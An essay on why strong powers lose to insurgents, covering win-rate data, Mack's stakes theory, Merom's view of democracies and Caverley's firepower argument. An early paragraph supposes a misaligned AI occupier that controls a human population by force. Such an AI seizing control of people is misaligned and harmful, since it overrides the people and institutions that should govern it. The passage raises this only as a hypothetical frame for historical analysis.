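# Why strong powers lose to insurgents: resolve, casualties, regime type and the case of an AI occupier

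## What it means for a strong power to lose to insurgents

Strong states have often lost wars to insurgents who had fewer soldiers, less money and poorer weapons. The American war in Vietnam is the best-known case. At the height of the war, the US Army moved almost a million soldiers a year into and out of the country and kept them fed, housed and armed. It repeatedly drove back the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas of the South) and the North Vietnamese army in battle and inflicted terrible losses on them, but North Vietnam won the war. In *On Strategy*, a study that the US Army War College published in 1981, Harry Summers recalls a conversation in Hanoi on 25 April 1975, a few days before Saigon fell. Summers, then a colonel on an American negotiating team, told a North Vietnamese colonel named Tu that Tu's side had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. Tu replied that this might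 be so, but "it is also irrelevant."

Some scholars argue that strong powers lose to insurgents because they have less at stake than people fighting for their own country. Others argue that democracies are especially likely to lose because voters will not tolerate the deaths of their soldiers or brutality towards civilians, but statistical comparisons have found little or no difference between the records of democracies and autocracies in such wars.

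The same question arises for an AI occupier, a hypothetical misaligned AI system (one with aims its makers did not intend) that controls a human population by force. It would have no voters, no soldiers to lose and no war-weariness, so whether people could outlast it depends partly on why strong powers have lost to insurgents in the past.

### Terms

An insurgency is a protracted armed struggle by a non-state group against the authority in power. The group fights mainly by guerrilla methods, avoiding pitched battles and depending on the civilians around it. Its opponent, whether a government or an occupying power, is called the counterinsurgent or incumbent. An occupier is a counterinsurgent fighting outside its own country, as France did in Algeria. It can withdraw to its own country, an option that a government fighting its own citizens usually lacks. That difference alone is reason to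 be careful about applying lessons from one to the other.

"Asymmetric conflict" is a wider term that covers any war in which one side has far more material power, including wars between states, such as Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935.

Resolve is how much a side will endure before it gives up its aim. Nobody can observe it directly, so a theory of resolve has to name something that could have been measured before the war ended, such as what each side stood to lose. The tempting alternative is to assume that the side that quit had less resolve, but then resolve can't explain why it quit.

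When leaders decide what losses to accept in a war, they have to consider their domestic audience, the people at home who can punish or remove them. This audience is the voters in a democracy and often army officers or the ruling party's elite in an autocracy. Researchers comparing regimes across many wars mostly use the Polity score, a 21-point scale from -10 (fully autocratic) to +10 (fully democratic). Many studies count a state as a democracy if it scores at least +6 or +7, which leaves a broad middle band of mixed regimes.

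### How scholars decide who won

Tu's reply is close to the rule that scholars now generally follow, which is to judge a war by what each side got politically. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas 2014) uses three outcomes, adapted from *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009), a study of counterinsurgency in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The incumbent wins if it defeats the rebels and destroys their organisation, or if the war ends without any political concession to them. The war is a draw if the incumbent has to grant some rebel demands in a settlement and neither side gets everything it wanted. The rebels win if the incumbent concedes all, or nearly all, of their demands. Battles won and ground captured count only through their effect on these results.

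Researchers score wars by political outcome partly because states fight for political ends, but there is also a technical reason. Much of the research asks whether military strength produces victory. If researchers scored each war by who had the upper hand militarily, the test would be circular, because strength would be part of the definition of victory.

The choice of rule changes who won in some famous cases. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, in *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study for the American research organisation RAND, point out that France appeared to have beaten the Algerian National Liberation Front in the 1950s, yet Algeria was independent by 1962. Britain likewise suppressed the Mau Mau rising in Kenya well before it gave up the colony in 1963. Both colonial powers won if we count only the fighting, but under the political rule the insurgents won in Algeria. Kenya is harder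 to classify because Britain was also leaving colonies that had no armed revolt in those years, and it is unclear how much of Kenyan independence was a concession to the rebels.

Military indicators can mislead during a war as well as after it. In early 1968 the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam in which they suffered heavy losses. Over the next year, a programme that encouraged guerrillas to change sides reported a rise in defectors from about 18,000 to more than 40,000. Many observers at the time saw Tet as an operational success for the American and South Vietnamese side. Connable and Libicki think it was the turning point against South Vietnam, because American political support for the war was crumbling at the same time.

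Political scoring has weaknesses too. RAND's analysts each judged the outcome of the insurgencies they had studied, and Connable and Libicki admit that people can disagree about individual cases. Studies also use different categories. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, recorded only whether the strong side won or lost, so he had to count every unclear ending as one or the other. The result can also depend on when a war is scored. Peru had roundly defeated the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, by 1992, but the movement was back about ten years later. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, but the government they had supported lasted until 1992, so a scorer who judged the outcome two years after the withdrawal would have found the Soviet Union's ally still in power.

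### The record

The longest count comes from Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), which grew out of the article and covers 200 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 2003. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by multiplying its armed forces by its population. He then halved the strong side's figure to allow for great powers' commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the result was still at least five times the weak side's figure. Strong actors won 71.5% of these wars overall, but their share fell from 88.2% in 1800–1849 to 79.5% in 1850–1899, 65.1% in 1900–1949 and 48.8% in 1950–1999.

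Other researchers have counted different sets of wars, and their rates differ accordingly.

| Count | Wars included | Share won by the stronger side or incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Arreguín-Toft | All asymmetric wars, 1800–1849 | 88% |
| Arreguín-Toft | All asymmetric wars, 1950–1999 | 49% |
| Lyall and Wilson | Great powers against insurgents, before the First World War | 81% |
| Lyall and Wilson | Great powers against insurgents, after the First World War | 40% |
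| Balcells and Kalyvas | Irregular (guerrilla) civil wars, 1944–2004 | 66% |
| RAND | 73 insurgencies since 1945 that had ended by 2006 | 38% |

The decline looks real. The strong side won 30 of 34 wars in the early nineteenth century, but only 21 of 43 in the late twentieth. Recoding one of the later wars as a win for the strong side would put its share back above half, but no plausible recoding of a few wars would close the gap between the two periods. A more serious worry is that the kind of war changed. Many of the earlier wars were colonial conquests, which Arreguín-Toft accepts are arguably a special case. He replies that they would have to be special in a way that cancels the expected effect of superior power. He also reports the same overall trend when he divides the data into ten-year or five-year periods.

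Arreguín-Toft's list includes wars between states, so on its own it cannot show that insurgents became harder to beat. Lyall and Wilson's figures cover only counterinsurgency and show an equally steep fall in the state's win rate. They attribute the fall mainly to the mechanization of armies after the First World War, while Arreguín-Toft points to the match between the two sides' strategies. The 60% of cases outside Lyall and Wilson's 40% win rate include draws as well as defeats, because they count a state as falling short whenever it fails to defeat the insurgents or has to meet at least some of the insurgents' demands.

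However, evidence from Balcells and Kalyvas suggests that guerrilla war is a poor way for rebels to win. In irregular civil wars, where lightly armed guerrillas face a regular army, incumbents won 66%, rebels won 11%, and 22% ended in draws. Rebels did far better in conventional civil wars, with front lines and heavy weapons on both sides, where incumbents lost about 40% of the time. Balcells and Kalyvas attribute guerrilla war's reputation for success to a few celebrated victories, such as those in China, Cuba and Vietnam, and to comparison with earlier times, when the state almost always won. They acknowledge that their result is weaker in a second data set with a lower threshold of deaths. Conventional wars were again less favourable to incumbents, but the advantage to rebels was no longer statistically reliable.

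Incumbents win two-thirds of guerrilla wars in one count and 38% of insurgencies in another, partly because the lists differ. RAND's analysts started from a general list of civil conflicts and kept some, such as Croatia's, that were hardly guerrilla wars. They scored 28 insurgencies as government victories, 26 as insurgent victories and 19 as mixed, and another 16 were still going on. If Balcells and Kalyvas had pooled their conventional and irregular wars, incumbents would have looked weaker in their count too.

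The gap between their 66% and Lyall and Wilson's 40% matters more for the question of strong powers. Most incumbents in civil wars are governments fighting at home, many of them poor and none able to withdraw to another country, whereas Lyall and Wilson's figure is for great powers. It would be a mistake to conclude that insurgents usually win, or to reassure a foreign occupier with the success rate of home governments. The strongest states once won these wars almost as a matter of course and later did not, and this change needs explaining.

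A win rate can depend heavily on when the outcomes are recorded. Arreguín-Toft left Afghanistan and Iraq out of his half-century figures because those wars had only just begun. His overall total seems to include them, apparently as victories for the strong side, because the four half-centuries add up to 141 wins in 198 wars, and 71.5% of 200 is 143. That was defensible at the time, since the United States had driven the Taliban from Kabul and Saddam Hussein from Baghdad. In August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul and the last American forces left, ending twenty years of military involvement, according to a fifth-anniversary statement by the Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the war. Whether this turned a win into a loss depends on whether the 2001 invasion and the insurgency after it count as one war or two. The insurgency, which the United States lost, is the relevant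 war for a study of occupation.

### Whether a power loses, how soon it quits, and why

Arguments about these wars tend to conflate whether a power loses, how soon it quits, and how many lives and how much money it spends. Losing is a political result, and a power can lose whether it leaves early or late. The United States stayed in Afghanistan for two decades and lost. Had it left after five years with the Taliban back in power, the war would still be listed as a loss, but the number of deaths and the amount spent would have been different.

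Balcells and Kalyvas think much of the popular belief that guerrillas have the advantage comes from mistaking long wars for lost ones. The irregular wars in their data lasted 113 months on average, against about 40 for conventional ones. Connable and Libicki found that insurgencies lasted a median of ten years and that governments had a weak tendency to do better the longer the war went on, which does not fit the common idea that insurgents win simply by lasting. When insurgents win, the government tends to collapse quickly once the war has turned against it, while defeated insurgencies fade slowly, sometimes for years after the outcome is settled.

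The distinction between losing and quitting matters for the dispute about democracy. Suppose democracies and autocracies lose equally often, but democracies leave after five years and autocracies after ten. A researcher who compares outcomes will find no effect of regime type, one who compares durations will find a large effect, and both will be right. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature could arise this way, so it helps to check whether a study measured outcomes or durations.

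It is hard to establish why a power lost, because different causes can lead to the same exit. One government may withdraw because voters have turned against the war, another because its generals want the troops elsewhere, and a third because a new leader wants to end a predecessor's commitment. A count of outcomes would list all three as defeats without distinguishing their causes. A cause of defeat also may not explain its timing. Arreguín-Toft objects that the best-known theory of resolve doesn't explain why some asymmetric wars end quickly and others drag on. To identify causes, researchers need evidence of what leaders feared and what pressure they faced when they decided to stop, and that evidence emerges slowly even for recent wars. The Afghanistan War Commission has had to ask Congress for more time, and its final report is now due in August 2027, six years after the last American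 troops left.

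## The view that strong powers lose because they have less at stake

The political scientist Andrew Mack proposed the theory of resolve that Arreguín-Toft criticised for not explaining timing. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack 1975) starts from a puzzle about Indochina. France had controlled the region for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, France sent nearly 200,000 troops but had to leave in 1954. The United States later sent 500,000 and also left. Both powers used far more force when they lost than France had needed to rule, so a shortage of force could hardly explain their defeats.

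Mack argued that the Vietnamese had more at stake than France or the United States. They were fighting foreign armies in their own country, whereas both powers would survive a defeat. An interest asymmetry exists when only one side's survival is at stake. He thought this asymmetry gradually turns the stronger side's domestic politics against the war.

### How the argument works

Insurgents in these wars could not invade the strong power's home country, and if they destroyed an army in the field, the strong power could raise and send another. Mack concluded that they could win only by wearing down its political capability to wage war, which strategists traditionally call its will. They also had to avoid defeat. Mack took their survival as given, because other specialists had studied it at length, and concentrated on why the strong power then left.

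The limits on the strong side were political, since none of these powers came close to using its full strength. By Mack's figure, American troops in Vietnam at the peak in 1968 made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. (Half a million troops from a country of about 200 million people is almost exactly a quarter of one per cent, so the figure is slightly low, but the point stands.)

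A battle could therefore matter far more politically than militarily. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, destroyed a French garrison that contained only 3% of French forces in Indochina. Although the United States was paying most of the cost of the war, the defeat left the French government politically unable to send more troops or continue. Mack saw the same pattern in the Tet Offensive. American commanders asked for another 200,000 men afterward, and the government refused such a request for the first time, even though the military situation had worsened.

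The war is total for the insurgents. Occupation gives groups that might otherwise quarrel a common enemy, and repression can create a national movement where hardly any existed. Mack thought people unite in this way only if they believe resistance is a realistic alternative to surrender and see the threat as one to the whole nation. The British did not face a united population in Malaya, where most of the insurgents were ethnic Chinese and the Malays did not join them.

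For the strong power the war is limited, so it has no automatic priority over the government's other goals. Britain suspended elections and formed a coalition government when Nazi Germany threatened it, but the United States did nothing similar over Vietnam. Supporters of a limited war have to compete for money, soldiers and political attention with people who want those resources for other purposes, such as public welfare. This competition hardly matters if the war ends quickly, but if it drags on, the government may raise taxes or introduce conscription, and the people affected ask why they should pay or serve.

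Mack calls the soldiers killed and equipment destroyed direct costs. They affect the outcome only when they lead to indirect costs, which are psychological and political. The same loss can have very different political effects depending on what people think the war is for. American soldiers fought well in the Second World War, but in the last years of the Vietnam War some mutinied, many deserted, and some murdered officers who sent their men on dangerous patrols.

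Mack applies the same reasoning to moral protest. He says the bombing of Dresden in 1945 produced no moral outrage in Britain, while the bombing of Vietnamese civilians produced a great deal in the United States. He overstates the contrast, since the Labour MP Richard Stokes condemned the Dresden raids in Parliament, but the American protest was much larger. Mack thinks people question the methods of a war much less when they believe their survival depends on it, so he does not conclude that the British were more callous.

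Eventually the quarrel about the war takes up time and goodwill that a government needs for its other aims, so even politicians who don't much care about the war have a reason to want it over. Mack argues that leaders give way because the balance between factions has moved against them. He does not claim that they come to see the war as wrong.

Algeria is Mack's fullest example. In 1954 François Mitterrand, then interior minister, said of the Algerian rebels that "the only negotiation is war." France eventually deployed 400,000 men, and General Massu broke the rebel network in Algiers with methods that included torture. The torture helped stir up opposition in France, but Mack thinks the main cause was the war's harm to the French themselves, as most French people had little sympathy for the rebels. Seven and a half years after Mitterrand's remark, Charles de Gaulle granted the rebels everything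 they had first demanded, with overwhelming public support.

### Regime type and the two exceptions

Mack argued that strong powers lose because they have less at stake, but he partly agreed with writers who blamed the freedom to dissent in democracies. The powers that conceded in Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Palestine and Indonesia were all democracies. American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam but caused much less controversy, because the press could not enter the battle zones in Laos.

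Mack gave regime type only a secondary role, however. He held that an open political system affects how divisions appear and how intense they become, but that the structure of the conflict causes them. People compete for resources under every political system, and in an autocracy they do so mostly within the ruling elite. Portugal's dictatorship, which fell to a military coup in 1974 during its wars in Africa, gave him a recent example. Cassidy, a US Army major who studied Russia's wars in Afghanistan and Chechnya, also concluded that small wars are difficult for every great power. If Mack is right, an autocracy with little at stake should tire of a long war too, though perhaps more slowly or less visibly.

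His conclusion that internal dissent lay behind every forced withdrawal from an asymmetric conflict went further than his own evidence. Earlier in the article, he had called outside pressure the critical factor in Indonesia. The United States threatened to cut off the Netherlands' Marshall Plan aid, on which Dutch post-war recovery depended, unless the Dutch settled with the nationalists.

Mack recognised two situations in which the strong side resists withdrawal much harder. One was in colonies with many European settlers, who would lose their political and economic dominance at independence. For them the war was not limited. They tried to prevent the home country from leaving, and if that failed they might break away and fight on alone. Algeria's settlers tried to break away and failed, while Rhodesia's white minority succeeded because Britain protested but did not send troops. After such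 a break both sides are fighting for survival, and almost nothing restrains the settlers' use of force. Mack expected the settlers to be more formidable opponents than the far richer country they had left.

Later events support only part of this. Rhodesia's settlers fought for years after 1975, but they accepted majority rule in 1979, and South Africa's white government gave up power in 1994. Both groups had a survival stake in Mack's sense. They may have given way partly because they could lose power without losing their lives, and many of them could emigrate. "Survival" covers several things, and people may fight much longer for some of them than for others.

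A distant power may also have strong interests at stake when its survival is not. *Great power interventions still predictable in an unpredictable world* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), which summarises research on four decades of great-power behaviour, describes the usual ones as protecting client governments, keeping influence and defending status. Mack's examples are the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Czechoslovakia processed raw materials for the Soviet bloc and formed a corridor from western Europe to the Soviet border. Soviet leaders also feared that Czechoslovak reforms would spread to the other satellite states and eventually to the Soviet Union.

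But these two cases are weak evidence about how long Moscow would have kept fighting a difficult war, because Soviet forces crushed the resistance quickly.

### The willingness to suffer

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, had already asked how far tolerance of costs can make up for a lack of strength. He quoted a prediction by Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, that the Americans would kill ten of his people for every soldier they lost and would still tire first. That happened in Vietnam, but it was not the usual pattern. According to Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, Rosen's study of 40 international wars found that a side with more strength but less tolerance of costs still had 60 to 40 odds of winning. With so few wars, that split is hard to distinguish from an even one, but it does not support the idea that the more determined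 side usually wins.

Later work also finds that material strength has some effect. The Kiel Institute's *Empirical study money wins wars* describes research on 700 wars between 1977 and 2013. When a government's revenue from commodity sales rose by 10% of GDP, its chance of a better result, such as a draw instead of a defeat, rose by 3.2 percentage points. That is a small gain from a very large increase in revenue, so other causes could still matter a great deal. In *Great Powers, Small Wars*, Deriglazova (2014) studied conflicts since 1945 between very unequal opponents, with case studies of British decolonisation and the 2003 Iraq war, and found that economics, domestic politics and international factors shaped events more than military capacity did.

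American strategy in Vietnam assumed that the communists would give up once they had suffered enough. This was reasonable in 1965, since communist guerrillas had faded away in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. Mueller estimates that the Vietnamese communists lost between 500,000 and 600,000 people in battle, or 2.5–3% of their pre-war population. Of the hundreds of participants in international wars since 1816, only a few had lost as large a share, mostly in the two world wars. Japan lost 1.4% in the Second World War before it surrendered.

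The estimate is rough, since Mueller had to guess how many South Vietnamese to count as part of the communist side. The official American figure was about 950,000, which he thinks is far too high. But the difference between the two sides is too large for such errors to matter. The 46,498 Americans killed in battle between 1965 and 1974 were about 0.02% of the US population, so the communists lost more than a hundred times as many in proportion to population.

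### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a side can suffer more than its opponent and still last longer. Suppose each side quits when its total losses reach the most it will accept. If V is that maximum and c is the side's losses per year, it lasts V/c years.

| Side | Most it will pay (V) | Cost per year (c) | Years until it quits (V/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
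| Strong power | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Insurgents | 900 | 60 | 15 |

The power leaves after five years, with losses of 100. By then the insurgents have losses of 300, but they could have continued for another ten years. They outlast the power because they are willing to accept nine times as much loss in total, even though they lose three times as much per year.

The power could reverse the result by punishment alone only if it pushed the insurgents' costs above 180 a year while keeping its own at 20. This is difficult because escalation usually raises both sides' costs. If both double, the power lasts two and a half years and the insurgents seven and a half, so the insurgents still win, and sooner. The power does better by lowering its own costs. At 5 a year, it could stay for twenty years, longer than the insurgents could.

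An economist would object that past losses are sunk costs, which can't be recovered and so shouldn't affect the decision to continue. A rational power in year five would compare what it still hopes to gain with what it still expects to lose. If it expected to win after one more year, with further losses of 20, it would stay. If it had known at the outset that winning would take fifteen years, with total losses of 300, it would never have started the war.

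One reply is that the strong power doesn't know at the outset how resolved the insurgents are. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that wars typically result from things nobody can observe beforehand, and an opponent's resolve is an obvious candidate. In 1965 John McNaughton, an American assistant secretary of defense, put the odds of success in Vietnam by 1968 at fifty-fifty. On this view, the length of the war matters because the power gradually learns how long the insurgents can hold out, and it leaves when the further losses and spending look too high.

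Past losses may also make leaders keep fighting, which is the opposite of what the V/c model predicts. *Will to Fight* (McNerney, Connable and colleagues, 2018), a RAND review of over 100 works, discusses Fred Iklé's argument that leaders often fight on to justify the losses already suffered. Losses would then make a war longer. Mack's theory is less vulnerable to this problem, because it does not require the leaders who began the war to change their minds. Taxpayers and conscripts care about the burden the war puts on them now. They can bring down a government that is still determined to justify its losses, and its successor may have fewer past decisions to defend.

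### Whether anyone can measure stakes before the outcome

The debate over Vietnam shows how easily an argument about resolve becomes circular. In a comment published with Mueller's article, Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution reasoned that because the United States was so much stronger, the explanation for its breaking first "must lie in the asymmetry of stakes." He was inferring the stakes from the outcome. Mueller inferred them from the communists' huge losses, which he took as a sign of how much they valued unification. An American official in 1965 could not have used either method to predict how the war would go.

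The two also disagreed about what North Vietnam had at stake. Mueller pointed out that it could have stopped fighting at any time and kept its own state in the north. Japan had no such option in 1945, yet it gave up after proportionately smaller losses. This counts against the view that how long a side endures depends on whether its survival is at stake. Mueller acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because Japan was facing invasion and certain defeat rather than a slow war of attrition.

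Betts answered that the communists saw the south as part of their own country, so unification may have been close to an absolute goal. Frederick Brown of the State Department traced this goal to a struggle for independence that began against the Chinese two thousand years earlier. Such history is better evidence than the war's outcome, because officials could have consulted it beforehand. Mueller replied that the Vietnamese had also accepted foreign rule for long periods, and that far fewer of them had died in their earlier struggles. He gives much of the credit to the communists' organisation, which was disciplined, largely free of corruption and very good at restoring morale after defeats. If he is right, a side with high stakes also needs an effective organisation to endure.

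Mack can partly answer the charge of circularity, because one measure of interest asymmetry, whether insurgents are able to invade the strong power's homeland, can be judged before anyone knows who wins. But almost no insurgents are able to, including those who lose, so this measure can't explain why outcomes differ. Britain was no more at risk of invasion from Malaya than France was from Algeria, yet Britain defeated the insurgents in Malaya. How much a government or its voters care about a particular war does vary, but it is much harder to measure independently of the result. Mack admitted that "interest" was a vague concept and that there were too few of these wars for the usual statistical tests. He presented his argument as a framework for studying cases, not a model that others could apply mechanically.

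Researchers have since found some independent measures. McNerney and colleagues cite work by Eric Larson, who found that the American public tolerated more casualties when it thought vital interests were at stake. Kertzer's *Resolve in International Politics* combines experiments with a study of great-power interventions between 1946 and 2003. In the experiments, Kertzer varied the situation and measured people's traits separately, and Kertzer (2019) describes resolve as an interaction between the two. *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (Kertzer 2017) reports that people's attitudes to time and risk help explain which costs of war matter most to them. These experiments avoid the circularity because they involve no outcome from which to infer resolve. However, an opinion about a military intervention is very different from a government's decision to end one.

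Stakes can change during a war, so measuring them at the start is not enough. In 1965 the reporter David Halberstam, later a pessimist about the war, called Vietnam perhaps one of five or six countries "truly vital to U.S interests." Soon afterwards the Indonesian communists suffered a disastrous defeat, and China turned inward during the Cultural Revolution. Mueller argues that these events made a communist advance across the region look less likely, so South Vietnam became less valuable to the United States just as the war's costs were rising. In the model, if V falls from 100 to 60 in the second year, the power quits after three years instead of five, although its yearly costs are the same. A researcher who looked only at the costs would wrongly conclude that they alone made it quit.

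Changing stakes also weaken Mack's claim that the structure of the conflict is what matters. The Vietnamese could not invade the United States in either 1965 or 1968, yet Americans' view of what was at stake changed between those years. Mack could reply that such changes are only possible in a limited war, because a country facing invasion can't decide that its survival has become less important. That is a fair reply, but it means that events outside the war help determine when the strong power leaves.

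### Mack's forecasts and the earlier victories

Most of Mack's cases were wars that insurgents had won, so their fit with his theory is unsurprising. Two conflicts that were still going on when he wrote, Portugal's wars in Africa and Britain's in Northern Ireland, provide a fairer test. He wrote in his conclusion that the question in both was no longer whether to withdraw but when and how. He was right about Portugal, which had left its African colonies by the end of 1975, but wrong about Britain. The British army's operation in Northern Ireland continued until 2007, nine years after a peace agreement that left the territory in the United Kingdom unless a majority chose otherwise.

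A defender of the theory could say that Northern Ireland resembles the settler cases, because it was part of the British state and had a Protestant majority that wanted to remain in it. But Mack had made that comparison himself and still expected a withdrawal. If an exception can explain a failed forecast afterwards but did not change the forecast beforehand, the theory is too flexible to be much use for prediction.

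The theory also has to explain why strong powers used to win. Nineteenth-century colonial powers were no more at risk of invasion by the peoples they conquered than France was by the Algerians, so they too had less at stake than their opponents. Yet they won most of those wars. States that start wars of any kind have also become less likely to win. Lindley and Schildkraut find that they won over 70% of the time before 1900 and only about a third of the time since 1945.

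Mack argues that the early colonial wars ended before their costs could cause trouble at home. Local armies met modern ones in open battle and lost quickly, and the victories made the wars more popular. In the model, a power that destroys its opponent in the first year has incurred costs of only 20, when it was willing to bear 100. Mack points to two exceptions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, in which the resistance was long and bitter and many people in Britain turned against the war. These cases support his view that long wars create opposition at home, but they don't show that opposition decides the result, since Britain conceded independence to most of Ireland but won the Boer War.

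This is a good answer, but it limits what the theory can explain. The change between the 1890s and the 1950s was in the insurgents' ability to survive, which Mack had deliberately set aside. Interest asymmetry may explain why a strong power gives up a long war, but not why the wars became long. Many of the armies that Europeans defeated were already willing to suffer, so nationalism does not seem to explain the change either, even if it made people in the colonies care more about foreign rule than their grandparents had. Mack quotes the military writer E. L. Katzenbach, who thought European forces had done so well because their opponents were ready to die "with glory, with honor, en masse, and in vain."

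## The view that democracies lose because they will not bear the dead or the brutality

Some insurgents had everything at stake and still lost, which is a problem for Mack's theory. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, the political scientist Gil Merom (2003) argues that the Algerians, who forced France out, were no more motivated than the Tibetans or the Kurds, who never won independence. He thinks the outcomes differed because China and Saddam Hussein's Iraq were dictatorships and could be as violent as they liked, while France was a democracy.

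The comparison is weaker evidence against Mack's theory than Merom supposes. China claims Tibet as its own territory and Iraq's Kurds live inside Iraq, so neither government saw its war as a distant one that it was free to leave. But the two theories do differ about dictatorships, since Mack's predicts that they will tire of wars in which they have little at stake and Merom's predicts that they will usually win them.

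### Sacrifice, brutality and the educated middle class

In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, Merom argues that to win a small war, his term for a war against much weaker insurgents, a state must be ready to lose its own soldiers and to hurt the population among whom the insurgents live. He thinks modern democracies fall short on both. He writes that they "find it extremely difficult to escalate the level of violence and brutality" far enough to win, a passage that Arreguín-Toft (2005) quotes as the essence of the book in a review of the same title.

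When an insurgency grows, the government sends more soldiers, and more of them die. People at home start to object to the deaths because the country's survival does not depend on the war. To lose fewer soldiers, the government turns to heavier and less discriminating force, which kills more civilians. A second group of critics then objects on moral grounds. If the government restrains the army to satisfy them, its own losses rise again and the first group grows.

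The moral critics come mainly from the educated middle class. Merom describes a normative gap between the methods the state is prepared to use and what these citizens will accept. He traces it to 1845, when French troops in Algeria suffocated 500 men, women and children sheltering in a cave, and members of parliament in Paris condemned the killing. The Boer War, the American conquest of the Philippines and France's suppression of a revolt in Damascus in 1926 caused similar outrage. These protests achieved little because most people ignored them, and France stayed in Algeria for more than a century after 1845. Mass media later gave the critics a far larger audience.

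Free institutions allow such a minority to change policy even while most voters support the war. Merom expects the government to resist at first, by misleading the public, then pressuring journalists, and eventually arresting opponents. By then the argument is about freedom at home as well as the war, and people who never cared about the insurgents or their country have a reason to want the war over. This is the cleverest part of the theory, because it explains how a government that is winning in the field and has majority support might still give up.

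Merom adds that other kinds of state are not prone to lose small wars, and that when they do, it is mostly for "realist reasons", such as a shortage of military power. This makes his theory hard to refute, because he can attribute any dictatorship's defeat to military failure. In a reading note on the book, *How democracies lose small wars* (French Ministry of Defence, 2013), Adrien Schu objects that the Soviet Union fought brutally in Afghanistan for nine years and lost, with no domestic outcry over its army's methods to explain the defeat. Merom could call that a realist defeat, but he rejects military explanations for the democracies' defeats because he thinks mistakes cannot cancel out an overwhelming advantage in resources, and the Soviet Union had such an advantage too.

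The theory also applies only to wars of a certain size, which the economist John Quiggin tries to quantify in *Merom review*. A typical small war costs between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. A government can fight a smaller war, like the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, with spare professional forces and finish before opposition forms. A larger one needs a national war effort, which people will rarely support for long against a distant insurgency.

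### Algeria and Lebanon

France's war in Algeria fits the theory best. During the Battle of Algiers in 1957 and afterwards, the army tortured prisoners, executed people without trial and forcibly moved whole communities. French intellectuals denounced these methods and called for independence. The state responded by intimidating its critics, and the domestic security service, the DST, arrested and tortured some French citizens as well as Algerians.

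Schu accepts Merom's reading of Algeria but doubts that it applies elsewhere. He knows of no other convincing case of a democracy turning despotic to prolong a small war. Algeria was legally part of France, so the government believed it was defending national territory, which probably explains why it treated its critics so harshly. If so, Algeria is an odd choice of main case for a theory about wars in which the strong side has little at stake.

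It is also unclear how much the moral protest mattered, since Mack attributed French opposition mainly to the war's toll on the French themselves. Merom can reply that the threat to democracy persuaded the majority to oppose the war. That threat was real, but much of it came from army officers and settlers who wanted to keep Algeria. They helped bring down the Fourth Republic in 1958, and a group of generals attempted a coup in 1961. Neither event had much to do with the repression of intellectuals.

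Merom's other detailed case is Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, wanted to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and install a friendly government in Beirut. The PLO's leaders did leave for Tunis, but an assassin killed Israel's chosen ally, Bashir Gemayel, soon after. Quiggin recounts that Israelis would not accept as many losses as they would in a war of survival, so Sharon relied on aircraft and artillery and left much of the ground fighting to a Lebanese Christian militia, the Phalangists. In September the Phalangists massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. The protests that followed in Israel spread far beyond the peace movement.

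Fear of losses led to methods that then caused moral outrage, which is very close to the sequence Merom describes. The timing fits less well. Quiggin thinks the massacres doomed the occupation within weeks, but Israel took three years to withdraw from most of Lebanon and held a strip of the south until 2000. The best-known movement for that final withdrawal, Four Mothers, campaigned mainly over the deaths of Israeli soldiers. Lebanon therefore supports Merom's claim about sacrifice at least as well as his claim about brutality.

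### Voters who prefer firepower

Merom explains why democracies give up small wars, but not why they keep starting them. A sensible democracy would stay out if its citizens would not bear the costs, yet democracies have become more involved in such wars over time. According to Caverley's *Democratic Militarism*, they took part in fewer than 15% of new international military interventions between 1960 and 1989, and in 30 of the 69 new conflicts between 2000 and 2009.

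Caverley (2009), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, argues that voters and civilian leaders were responsible for American failure in Vietnam, and that they understood quite well what they were choosing. The "myopia" of the title refers to the standard explanation, that an army devoted to conventional war could not see what the conflict required.

The theory is about who bears the burden of a war. A state can fight with more labour (soldiers) or more capital (aircraft, artillery and ammunition). Soldiers come from ordinary families, especially under conscription, while richer people pay most of the taxes that buy equipment. In 2005 the top fifth of American earners paid 69% of federal taxes and the middle fifth paid 9%. So the median voter, who is in the middle of the income range and whose support politicians need, benefits from an army that spends money to save soldiers. But capital is a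 poor substitute for labour against insurgents, because protecting villages and learning who the guerrillas are takes a lot of people.

Some invented numbers show why a voter might support a war that is likely to fail. Suppose victory is worth 100 to every citizen.

| Way of fighting | Chance of winning | Expected benefit | Average cost per citizen | Cost to the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
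| Many soldiers | 60% | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Heavy firepower | 30% | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Either war costs the average citizen 10 more than it is worth, so the country should stay out. But the median voter comes out 20 ahead if the army fights with firepower, because richer taxpayers cover most of the bill. This voter therefore supports both going to war and fighting it badly. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver with theft insurance is more willing to park on the street.

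Both theories predict that democracies will use a lot of firepower and often fail, but they disagree about what the public wants. Merom expects the government to want to continue the bombing and educated critics to pressure it to stop. Caverley expects ordinary voters to pressure leaders to continue, even if the leaders doubt that bombing works. In Merom's account, democracies give up a method that would have won the war. Caverley thinks they keep using a method that will not win, even after it fails, because the voters' incentives stay the same.

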